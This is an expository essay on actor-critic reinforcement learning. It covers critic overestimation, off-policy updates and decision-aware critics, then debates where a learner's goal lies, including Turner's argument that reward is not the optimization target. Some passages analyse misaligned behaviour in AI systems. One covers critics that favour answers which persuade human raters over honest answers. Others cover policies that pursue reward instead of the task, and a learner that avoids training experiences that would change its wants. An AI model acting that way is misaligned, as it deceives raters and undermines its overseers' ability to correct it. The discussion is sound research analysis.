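Suppose a task lasts one step and action a earns a reward of −a², so the best action is 0. Suppose also that the critic estimates this reward as −a² + ca, where c is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The actor follows the critic's gradient to a = ½ if c is +1 and to a = −½ if c is −1. In both cases, the critic's estimate for the chosen action is +¼, but the true reward is −¼. The actor therefore reaches an action that the critic overestimates, even though the critic's error averages zero for any fixed action.

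In a longer task, the critic's targets include its own estimate for the next action. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) describes the resulting loop, in which the learner favours actions with inflated values and bootstrapping passes the inflation back to earlier states. If every state added an overestimate of ½ and the discount factor were 0.99, the critic's targets would eventually be 49.5 too high. Such a uniform error would not mislead the actor, but in practice the inflation differs between actions.

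*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) introduced twin delayed DDPG (TD3) to counter this. TD3 trains two critics towards the same target, which uses the lower of their two estimates:

y = r + γ min{ Q̂₁(s′,a′), Q̂₂(s′,a′) }

where a′ is the actor's next action plus a little noise. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, TD3 also updates the actor less often than the critics, so that they can improve before the actor follows them. This is a practical relative of the two timescales in the convergence theorems.

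Suppose the example has a second critic with its own independent c. If the actor has climbed the first critic to a = ½, the first critic's error there is +½, and the second's is +½ or −½ with equal probability. The lower estimate is therefore equally likely to be ½ too high or ½ too low, so its average error is zero. For an action that the actor did not choose for its high estimate, each critic's error is independently +½ or −½ with equal probability, and the lower of the two averages −¼. TD3 can therefore underestimate values, as the 2025 paper on estimation bias also notes.

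TD3 uses the lower estimate only in the critics' target. Its actor still follows the gradient of the first critic alone, as the update in *Enhancing sample efficiency in reinforcement-learning-based flow control* (2026) shows, so in the one-step example it would still settle at ½ or −½. Taking the lower estimate keeps inflated values from spreading but does not improve the actor's current choice.

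Soft actor-critic (SAC) uses a random policy and adds a reward for randomness, scaled by a number called the temperature. For a fixed critic, a sufficiently flexible actor chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q̂/temperature). If the critic overrates an action by 1, that action becomes too likely relative to the others, by a factor of 2.7 at a temperature of 1 and 148 at a temperature of 0.2. The reward for randomness weakens the actor's preference for overrated actions, but it also makes the objective differ from J even when the critic is exact. Common implementations also have the actor follow the gradient of the lower of two critics' estimates. In the example, this leads to the right action when the critics' errors have opposite signs, but not when they have the same sign.

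The 2018 paper reported that DDPG overestimates values and that an earlier remedy, double Q-learning, did not eliminate the problem. *Hybrid TD3* (2026) measured bias on four robot manipulation tasks with heavily randomised conditions. Its SAC baseline also strongly overestimated values, while the paper's TD3-based method had a bias near or slightly below zero and earned the highest final return on all four tasks. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) used a different safeguard, discarding the highest values from the critic's target, and removing it substantially worsened performance. Both results suggest that controlling overestimation matters in practice. However, an average bias near zero is still weak evidence that the critic steers the actor in a sound direction, because errors of opposite sign for different actions can cancel out.

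### The term that off-policy actors drop

DDPG, TD3 and SAC also learn from stored experience, much of it from earlier policies. The actor's update would therefore differ from the gradient even if the critic were exact.

Let D(s) be the share of state s in the stored data. A natural objective for off-policy learning is the value of the current policy averaged over these states, Σₛ D(s)V_γ(s). Its gradient is

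Σₛ D(s) Σₐ [ ∇π(a|s) Q_γ(s,a) + π(a|s) ∇Q_γ(s,a) ]

Off-policy actor-critic methods usually keep the first term and drop the second, because ∇Q_γ is hard to estimate. In the proof of the on-policy theorem, the awkward terms cancelled because the next state had the same distribution as the current one, which need not be true of stored data.

Suppose the current policy always faces situation X and then situation Y. It cannot tell them apart, so it chooses the first of two actions with the same probability p in both. That action earns 1 in X and −2 in Y, and the other action earns nothing. The expected total return is p − 2p = −p, so p should fall. But three quarters of the stored states are X, because the data come from an older policy that often quit after X. Without discounting, the retained term changes p in proportion to ¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−2) = ¼, so p rises. The dropped term contributes ¾ ×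 (−2) = −1½, because raising p also lowers the expected reward after X, and the full derivative is ¼ − 1½ = −1¼.

If X and Y had separate parameters, the shortened update would correctly raise the probability of the first action in X and lower it in Y. The omission causes trouble when an actor with limited capacity must do worse in one state to do better in another.

One can restore the missing term by changing the weights on states. The correct weights m satisfy

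m(s′) = D(s′) + γ Σₛ m(s) P(s,s′)

so each state also gets credit for the states that lead to it. In the example, m is ¾ for X and 1 for Y, which gives ¾ − 2 = −1¼, as it should. *Provably Convergent Two-Timescale Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Function Approximation* (2019) uses an additional "emphasis critic" to learn such weights. It trains its critics by methods related to gradient TD, which avoid the divergence of ordinary TD on off-policy data, and claims the first convergence proof for a two-timescale method of this kind. The paper leaves nonlinear critics to future work, so the proof does not cover DDPG, TD3 or SAC.

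### Training the critic for the actor's benefit

Most critics learn to predict values as accurately as possible, although the actor needs only the part of the value function that affects its update. Vaswani, Babanezhad and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Aware Actor-Critic with Function Approximation and Theoretical Guarantees*, derive a joint objective for the two parts from a lower bound on the improvement in J. In its simplest form, for a change u in the policy,

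J(new) − J(old) ≥ ĝ·u − ½(1/η + 1/c)|u|² − (c/2)|∇J − ĝ|²

where ĝ is the gradient estimated with the critic's help, η is a step size small enough for the curvature of J, and c > 0 sets a trade-off. The actor chooses u to maximise the first two terms on the right. The critic minimises the error in the last.

With the best u, the right side equals

(c/2) [ |ĝ|² η/(η + c) − |∇J − ĝ|² ]

For small enough c, this is positive exactly when |ĝ| is greater than |∇J − ĝ|. Vaswani and colleagues therefore guarantee that the learner can find a step that improves J whenever the error in the estimated gradient is smaller than the estimate itself. This version of the guarantee applies to a policy with a separate parameter for each action in each state. The general version covers any form of actor and critic, including neural networks, but it measures the error differently and accounts for what the actor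 can represent.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary for improvement. In the earlier two-state example, where the critic rated B above A by h, any h above 1 made the actor improve J, but at p = q = ½ this condition requires h to be above 2. A learner also cannot check the condition directly, because it has no access to the true gradient.

When the critic's error is larger, Vaswani and colleagues prove convergence to a neighbourhood of a stationary point, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the critic's loss. Unlike the two-timescale theorems, this result requires neither a linear critic nor an assumption about how fast the Markov chain mixes. It requires the actor's objective at each round to be smooth and to have a gradient-domination property. It takes the critic's error as given, so it does not guarantee that training will make the error small.

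The critic's loss depends on how one represents the policy. For a policy represented by its action probabilities, the loss in each state is

E[x] + (1/c) log E[exp(−cx)], with x = Q − Q̂

where the average is over the policy's actions. If x is the same for every action, the loss is zero. For small errors it is approximately c/2 times the variance of x across actions. The loss thus ignores exactly the kind of error that acts as a baseline.

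In Vaswani and colleagues' example, one action earns 2 and another earns 1, and a critic with a single parameter ω estimates them as −2ω and ω. Suppose the policy chooses the better action 10% of the time. Minimising the squared error gives estimates of about −0.77 and 0.38, so the actor makes the better action even rarer. Minimising the decision-aware loss gives ω = −⅓ and estimates of ⅔ and −⅓. Both are too low by 4/3, but the difference between them is exactly right, and the actor learns the better action. (The paper says that the squared loss fails when the initial probability is below 2/5. The loss as defined gives a threshold of 1/5.)

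Vaswani and colleagues also tested critics of different sizes on Cliff World, a small grid where the learner must avoid a cliff. With 80 features, the choice of loss made no difference. With 60 or 40, a critic trained on the squared error of its action values led the actor to a suboptimal policy. The decision-aware loss always led to the best policy, and fastest. A third critic, trained on the squared error of the advantages, reached the best policy almost every time. Much of the benefit in this task therefore came from ignoring errors shared by all actions in a state, which a designer can do without the full joint objective.

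## Where to locate the goal: the reward, the critic, the pair or the trained policy

Researchers who accept the same equations for an actor-critic learner can disagree about its goal. Konda and Tsitsiklis treat the learner as doing gradient ascent on J. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that a trained policy will generally not have reward as its main aim. Other proposals locate the goal in the critic's estimates, in the actor and critic as a pair, or in each separately.

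We can compare the proposals by asking whether each proposed goal predicts which way the policy moves during training and how the learner responds when the designer changes the rewards, and whether it gives any information about the policy's behaviour after training ends.

### The reward objective

Konda and Tsitsiklis view the method as a stochastic gradient algorithm on the actor's parameters. On this view, J is the goal and the critic is a tool. They remark that the critic approximates a projection of Q, and that a quite different critic, such as one that solves a least-squares problem on a batch of data, could replace it if it approximated the same projection. If designers can replace the critic without changing where the policy goes, the critic is not a promising place to look for the goal. One can also calculate J from the task and the policy, without watching the learner.

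The obvious objection to saying that a learner maximises J is critic bias, which made J fall from every starting point in the earlier two-state example. Konda and Tsitsiklis can reply that moving λ towards 1 shrinks the bias, but this helps only learners whose designers have done it. The claim is therefore only as strong as the bound on the learner's critic bias, and the convergence theorems give no such bound for the neural-network critics in current algorithms.

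When the bias is small, J also predicts where the learner will end up after a change of reward, but not how it will first respond. Suppose the café's owner still tosses a fair coin on dirty mornings, and the critic stores one number, the difference in value between a clean machine and a dirty one, which has settled at 6. Customers then stop noticing the quality of the coffee, so a clean machine earns 2 a day, the same as a dirty one. If p is the probability of descaling, J is now 2/(1 + p), and the best policy is never to descale. But the actor keeps raising p as long as the critic's number is above 2. If the critic's step size is 0.1 and the estimate of the average reward is exact, the number takes about six weeks to fall that far. Meanwhile, an actor with a step size of 0.01 raises p from 50% to about 53%, which lowers J.

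J gives little information about behaviour after training, because it averages rewards over the situations that come up in the training environment. Two policies with the same J may act differently in a situation that training never produced.

### The critic's estimates

During those six weeks, the critic's number predicts the actor's direction better than the rewards, which don't predict it at all. The same is true over any short stretch of training in which the actor relies on the critic. It is clearest in methods such as DDPG, where the actor directly follows the gradient of the critic's output.

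The case for putting the goal in the critic also draws on neuroscience. In mammals, the basal ganglia act much like an actor and the dopamine system much like a critic. If a red light comes on three seconds before each food pellet, a hungry mouse's dopamine release gradually moves from the pellet to the light. If the pellet follows the light only half the time, the mouse releases roughly half as much dopamine at each. The most ambitious reading of this evidence is that a person's values, even for abstractions such as freedom, are the estimates of such a critic.

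Some findings fit that reading. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) found that monkeys' dopamine neurons respond to the prospect of learning about a coming reward, even when the information cannot change the reward. Brain imaging in people shows similar activity for money and social rewards. But nobody has directly recorded the human critic at work during complex decisions about abstract matters. The dopamine response to four pellets is also much smaller if the animal has recently received ten. The signal therefore depends on the animal's history as well as the outcome, which makes it harder to identify a fixed goal.

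Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, has a related theory. In a comment on Turner's essay, he describes a learner with a predictive model of the world and actor-critic parts that use TD learning, and says the human brain works very roughly like this. He calls the proposal a conjecture. In his theory, the brain has several critic-like predictors, and the one that most affects what people want predicts how good or bad a thought is. The reward function that trains it responds to thoughts as well as events. Imagining a friend's disapproval can therefore be unpleasant even when the friend will never find out, which could explain why many people stay honest when nobody is checking.

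A critic has the most direct influence on behaviour in a system that searches before it acts. The actor proposes an action, a model predicts the outcome, the critic scores the prediction, and the system acts only if the score is high enough. If the café ran such a system, then on a dirty morning it would compare the 2 from opening with the value the critic assigns to the benefit of a clean machine. If that value were 6, the system would descale the machine. If an engineer changed the value to 1, it would open that same morning. Researchers could inspect and adjust one set of weights, the critic's, which is part of its appeal to people who want to control what an AI system pursues.

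In the learners covered by the convergence theorems, by contrast, the policy chooses actions without using the critic once training ends. The engineer could then change the critic's number to anything without affecting when the café opens and closes.

Even in people, preferences do not seem to be just the activity of a critic. Heroin would produce a very large reward signal, yet most people who have never taken it do not want it. They avoid it through learned habits and plans, which belong to the actor. A copy of only the reward circuitry and the critic from such a person's brain would leave out their rejection of heroin.

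A defender can answer that the critic trained those habits, and that when people think the choice through, the critic also evaluates the withdrawal and poverty they foresee. The example also confuses a large reward with a high estimate from the critic. There is no particular reason to expect a high estimate from a critic that has never been trained on heroin use. A more convincing form of the objection is that once an actor has learned to avoid a situation, the critic receives no more data about it, and its estimate there can be badly wrong without affecting behaviour.

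Even a critic that controls behaviour may not score it the way its designer intended. Suppose people rate a chatbot's answers and a critic learns to predict the ratings. The critic could predict them fairly well by giving low scores to statements that conflict with the system's own model of the facts, but it would do better by giving low scores to statements the rater will think are false, because raters approve of errors they do not notice. Training for accurate prediction therefore favours scoring answers by how well they persuade the rater rather than by how honest they are.

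### Means and ends in the critic's values

Another problem with treating a critic's estimates as a list of goals is that they combine what is rewarding now with what leads to reward later. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study reward functions with this defect in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. In their opening example, an AI assistant sees someone choose vegetables over ice cream. If the person chose vegetables only for health reasons, an assistant that infers a love of vegetables will keep cooking them instead of looking for a healthier ice cream.

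Let r(s) be the true reward in state s, and let V*(s) be the state's value under the best policy. Marklund and colleagues say that a substitute reward r̂ conflates reward and value if there are numbers c > 0, k and β, with β above 0 and at most 1, such that

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V*

The number β is the degree of conflation. The definition allows any c and k because rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it does not change which policies are best.

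The example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and trying to move on succeeds with only a small probability ε at each step. Success leads to the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. The learner can stay there indefinitely or move on to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M and then sends the learner back to the common state.

The best policy always moves on and earns ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step, which is 1.12 for the paper's illustrative values of M = 20 and ε = 1/15. If the common state has value 0, solving the Bellman equation gives values of about 16.8 for the instrumental goal and 18.9 for the terminal goal. The instrumental goal is therefore nearly as valuable as the terminal goal, even though it has the lowest reward of any state.

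Suppose a learner maximises (1 − β)r + βV*. Staying at the instrumental goal gives −1 + 17.8β per step, and always moving on gives 1.12 + 0.98β. Staying is better once β exceeds about 0.13, and the learner then earns a true reward of −1 per step forever, the worst possible result. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, a β of just over 0.011 is enough to make staying better.

The theorem generalises this calculation within the three-state example. For any positive lower limit on β, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises r̂ earns −1. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures where highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and valuable but unrewarding ones are easy, but they leave a general theorem to future work. They caution that their definition is probably too strict to hold exactly in practice.

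Conflation can arise from ordinary reward learning. A common method fits a reward function to people's choices between short sequences of events, assuming that people count only the rewards within each sequence. If people also count what they expect to follow, the fitted reward is wrong. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data on single transitions, and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals V* plus a constant, so β is 1.

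The paper is about reward functions, but its argument can be extended to critics. A critic that is exact for the best policy holds V*. A learner that treated these estimates as ends would stay at the instrumental goal, where the estimate is always 16.8, because always moving on gives an average of only 2.1. An actor trained by the same critic moves on, because the TD error includes the change in value between successive states, and moving raises the value from 16.8 to 18.9 while staying leaves it unchanged. Over a long path, these changes cancel and only the rewards are left. The critic helps the actor increase J as long as the actor does not treat value as reward.

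So one cannot read a learner's goals directly from its critic. Someone with exact values could use the Bellman equation to recover the rewards, up to a constant, but would also need to know the policy and the transition probabilities. A designer who used a critic's estimates as another system's reward would risk the failure in the example.

### The pair and its fixed point

If neither J nor the critic predicts everything, the goal might belong to the actor and critic together. The natural candidate is their joint fixed point (θ*, v*), described earlier.

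*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) collects earlier definitions of an agent, two of which help to assess this candidate. Flint (2020) defines an optimising system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations. A converging pair fits this definition well. The pair's two equations include λ, the discount factor and the critic's features, so they give the correct average direction even when the critic is biased. If the reward changes, one can solve them again to predict the new resting point.

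Orseau and colleagues (2018) instead ask how far an objective compresses the description of a system's behaviour. The pair does badly on this test because finding the fixed point requires the rewards, the transition probabilities, the family of policies, and the critic's features and λ. Someone who had all of these could simulate the learner instead. "It maximises J" is a much shorter description, and it is useful because it lets someone predict the outcome without knowing how the critic works.

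The pair may also have no fixed point. With an exact critic, the café actor's expected update is positive at every finite θ, so the policy keeps approaching always descaling, but the pair never reaches a point where both updates are zero. Other learners have a whole range of fixed points, as earlier examples showed.

The pair's equations explain results that J cannot, such as why a change in λ reversed what the café's actor learned. That makes them a good account of the mechanism, but they would explain it just as well without mentioning goals. After training, the pair adds nothing to the policy, since the policy no longer uses v*.

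### Two agents with different goals

Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

They turn this into an experimental procedure. An experimenter changes the rule by which one variable depends on others, lets any learning converge, and checks whether another variable's rule has changed. A variable D counts as a decision if its rule responds to changes in the rule for a variable U, but stops responding when D can no longer affect anything. U counts as a utility, something that matters for its own sake, if D's rule still responds when U has no further effects.

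When the procedure is applied to a model of an actor-critic learner in a one-step task, it finds two agents with different goals. The critic estimates the reward for each action, and the actor chooses an action after seeing the estimates. The actor's utility is Y, the critic's estimate for the chosen action. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the reward.

Suppose action a earns 1 and action b earns 0. The critic's estimates are (1, 0), and the actor chooses a. The experimenter then swaps the rewards. The actor still chooses a if the critic's estimates stay fixed, but switches to b if the critic adapts to (0, 1). The actor therefore responds to rewards only through the critic's estimates. This also explains the six weeks in the café, when the critic was adjusting to the new takings and the actor was still following the old estimates.

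The model works less well if we take the critic's utility literally. Suppose action a always earns 1, while b earns 0 or 4 with equal probability. An ordinary critic whose actor tries both actions settles at the averages, (1, 2), so the actor comes to prefer b, and the critic's mean squared error on b is 4. If the critic instead rated b at 0, the actor would choose a and the error would be zero. Kenton and colleagues assume that every agent makes the best choice in every situation, so by their assumptions the critic should underrate b. Ordinary critics do not do this, because they move each estimate towards the observed reward without accounting for how the change will affect the actor. Such a critic minimises prediction error for a given policy, but does not choose its estimates to steer the actor towards rewards that are easier to predict.

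Kenton and colleagues also describe the same learner without the critic's estimate and error. The procedure then finds one agent, whose decision is the action and whose utility is the reward. They regard both descriptions as accurate and say that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the model includes. A third description, which Paul Christiano raised with them in 2019, treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of its environment. Standard analysis of this description implies that the system is not trying to influence the state or the reward. Kenton and colleagues reject this conclusion and say that researchers need a concept of incentives that captures the joint influence of the actor and critic.

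Their procedure is a systematic version of the earlier test in which the designer changed the rewards. It could expose a biased learner, such as the two-state learner whose actions respond only to differences in immediate reward.

Under this approach, a trained system usually does not count as an agent. An existing thermostat would not adapt if someone altered the heater to cool the room, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that in most reinforcement learning the training process is an agent but the policy it produces generally is not, because the policy's parameters no longer change. However, a policy that can observe the results of its earlier actions, as a language model can within a conversation, may adapt even with fixed parameters.

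### The trained policy

Turner looks for the goal in the trained policy, which Kenton and colleagues would usually not count as an agent. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He expects few trained policies to fit this definition.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Turner argues that the updates strengthen whatever processing led to the rubbish reaching the bin, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. They don't tend to strengthen planning for button presses in particular unless the robot was already choosing actions because they would lead to a press. A robot that wasn't doing this has no evident reason to press the button if it later works out what the button does. Turner concludes that reward is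 best understood as a reinforcement schedule that shapes the policy, not as a statement of what the policy values.

Turner also answers the argument that training selects for policies that get a lot of reward. If the only red object in the training environment is the goal, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting reward. The maze experiments described earlier, in which trained policies ran to the corner instead of the cheese, are a real example of this ambiguity. He points out that theorems that guarantee an optimal policy require the learner to try everything, which no learner in the real world can do.

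In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, including PPO and REINFORCE. PPO is an actor-critic method, but its policy does not use the critic to choose actions. The essay therefore does not cover systems that search with a critic.

The argument also needs a small correction for actor-critic learners. The TD error, or some other estimate of advantage, strengthens an action, and this estimate can be positive even when the reward is zero. The critic's estimates are therefore part of the reinforcement schedule, and errors in them can strengthen behaviour that the rewards would not have supported.

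In the comments on the essay, Christiano replies that if a system understands the world well, choosing actions because they should lead to reward will tend to get more reward than trying to complete the task, so he expects gradient descent to select such policies over time. Byrnes points to incomplete exploration. Reward and task completion may go together in the first examples a learner meets, and it might come to want either. If it wants task completion and understands its own training, it might then avoid the experiences that would change this. Christiano answers that incomplete exploration would produce a preference for the task only if the reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he considers an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden also doubts Byrnes's account in cases where there are always small deviations between reward and task completion.

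A simple calculation shows what this dispute depends on. Suppose reward and task completion come apart in a share ρ of training episodes, and that pursuing the reward in those episodes earns g more. Let x be the probability that the policy does so, set by a single logistic parameter. The slope of the expected reward is then

ρ g x(1 − x)

If ρ is zero, this slope is zero and training does not push the policy towards reward. With ρ = 0.01, g = 1 and an initial x of 0.001, an actor that follows the gradient exactly takes about 100,000 units of its own time to reach x = ½. In effect, Christiano's reply is that ρ is above zero in practice, and Byrnes's is that x may stay close to zero throughout training.

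The same calculation helps with another exchange in the comments. Wei Dai imagines a learner that receives the reward as an input and considers whether to increase that number. He argues that training would favour a version that decided to. Quintin Pope objects that no gradient points towards a decision the learner never tries. Matthew Gray replies that if some parameter already affects how strongly the policy aims at reward, the gradient will increase it. With the numbers above, the expected gradient on that parameter is positive, as Gray says. But the policy would pursue reward over the task only about once in 100,000 episodes, so Pope is right that most training runs of ordinary length would contain few examples or none.

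Raising the starting value of x to 0.1 cuts the time it takes to reach one half from about 100,000 units to about 1,300. A language model may start with a much higher x than the robot in the example, because it has read a lot about rewards, tests and training before reinforcement learning begins. In 2022 Turner wrote that he had not yet tried to analyse the effect of pretraining. In 2025 he conceded that reinforcement learning from human feedback may well strengthen thoughts about reward in such models, and said that the question is empirical.

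### Disagreements about facts and about words

The table applies the three questions to each proposal.

| Where the goal is | Direction of learning | Response to a changed reward | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | Predicts it where the critic bias is smaller than the gradient | Predicts the eventual policy if the bias is small, but not the first updates | Silent about new situations |
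| The critic's estimates | Predict it if the actor relies on them | Predict the first updates, until the estimates change | Matter only if the system consults the critic when it acts |
| The pair | Its equations predict the average path | Its equations predict the new path, once solved again | Adds nothing to the policy |
| Two agents | The actor follows the critic, and the critic follows the rewards | The critic adapts first, then the actor | Usually no agent remains |
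| The trained policy | Makes no prediction | A frozen policy does not respond | Predicts it if tests in new situations support the attribution |

Several of the apparent conflicts come from different uses of the word "goal". One commenter on Turner's essay avoids confusion by separating the optimisation target of the learning algorithm from that of the policy. Konda and Tsitsiklis make a claim about the algorithm and Turner makes one about the policy, so both can be right about the same learner. For example, training could increase J and produce a robot whose aim is to put rubbish in bins. Chris van Merwijk says in the same thread that whether to call reward an "objective" is a question of terminology, and that he and his co-authors already understood reward as reinforcing existing computations when they wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Kenton and colleagues disagree with Turner about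 whether a frozen policy can have a goal, but they agree that it will not respond to a change in the rewards.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same vocabulary. The size of the critic bias has to be measured, and Wei and colleagues measured something close to it when they compared average updates with the true gradient. We can find out whether an artificial system's critic directly affects its decisions by reading the code, or by changing the critic and watching what the system does. Nobody can yet run that test on the human brain for decisions about something like freedom.

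The dispute between Turner and Christiano is factual too. It depends on how often the policy must choose in training between reward without the task and the task without reward, and on how often it takes the reward. Researchers can count both in a training run. They can then offer the trained policy the same choice, which is the one in Turner's definition, in situations that did not occur in training.
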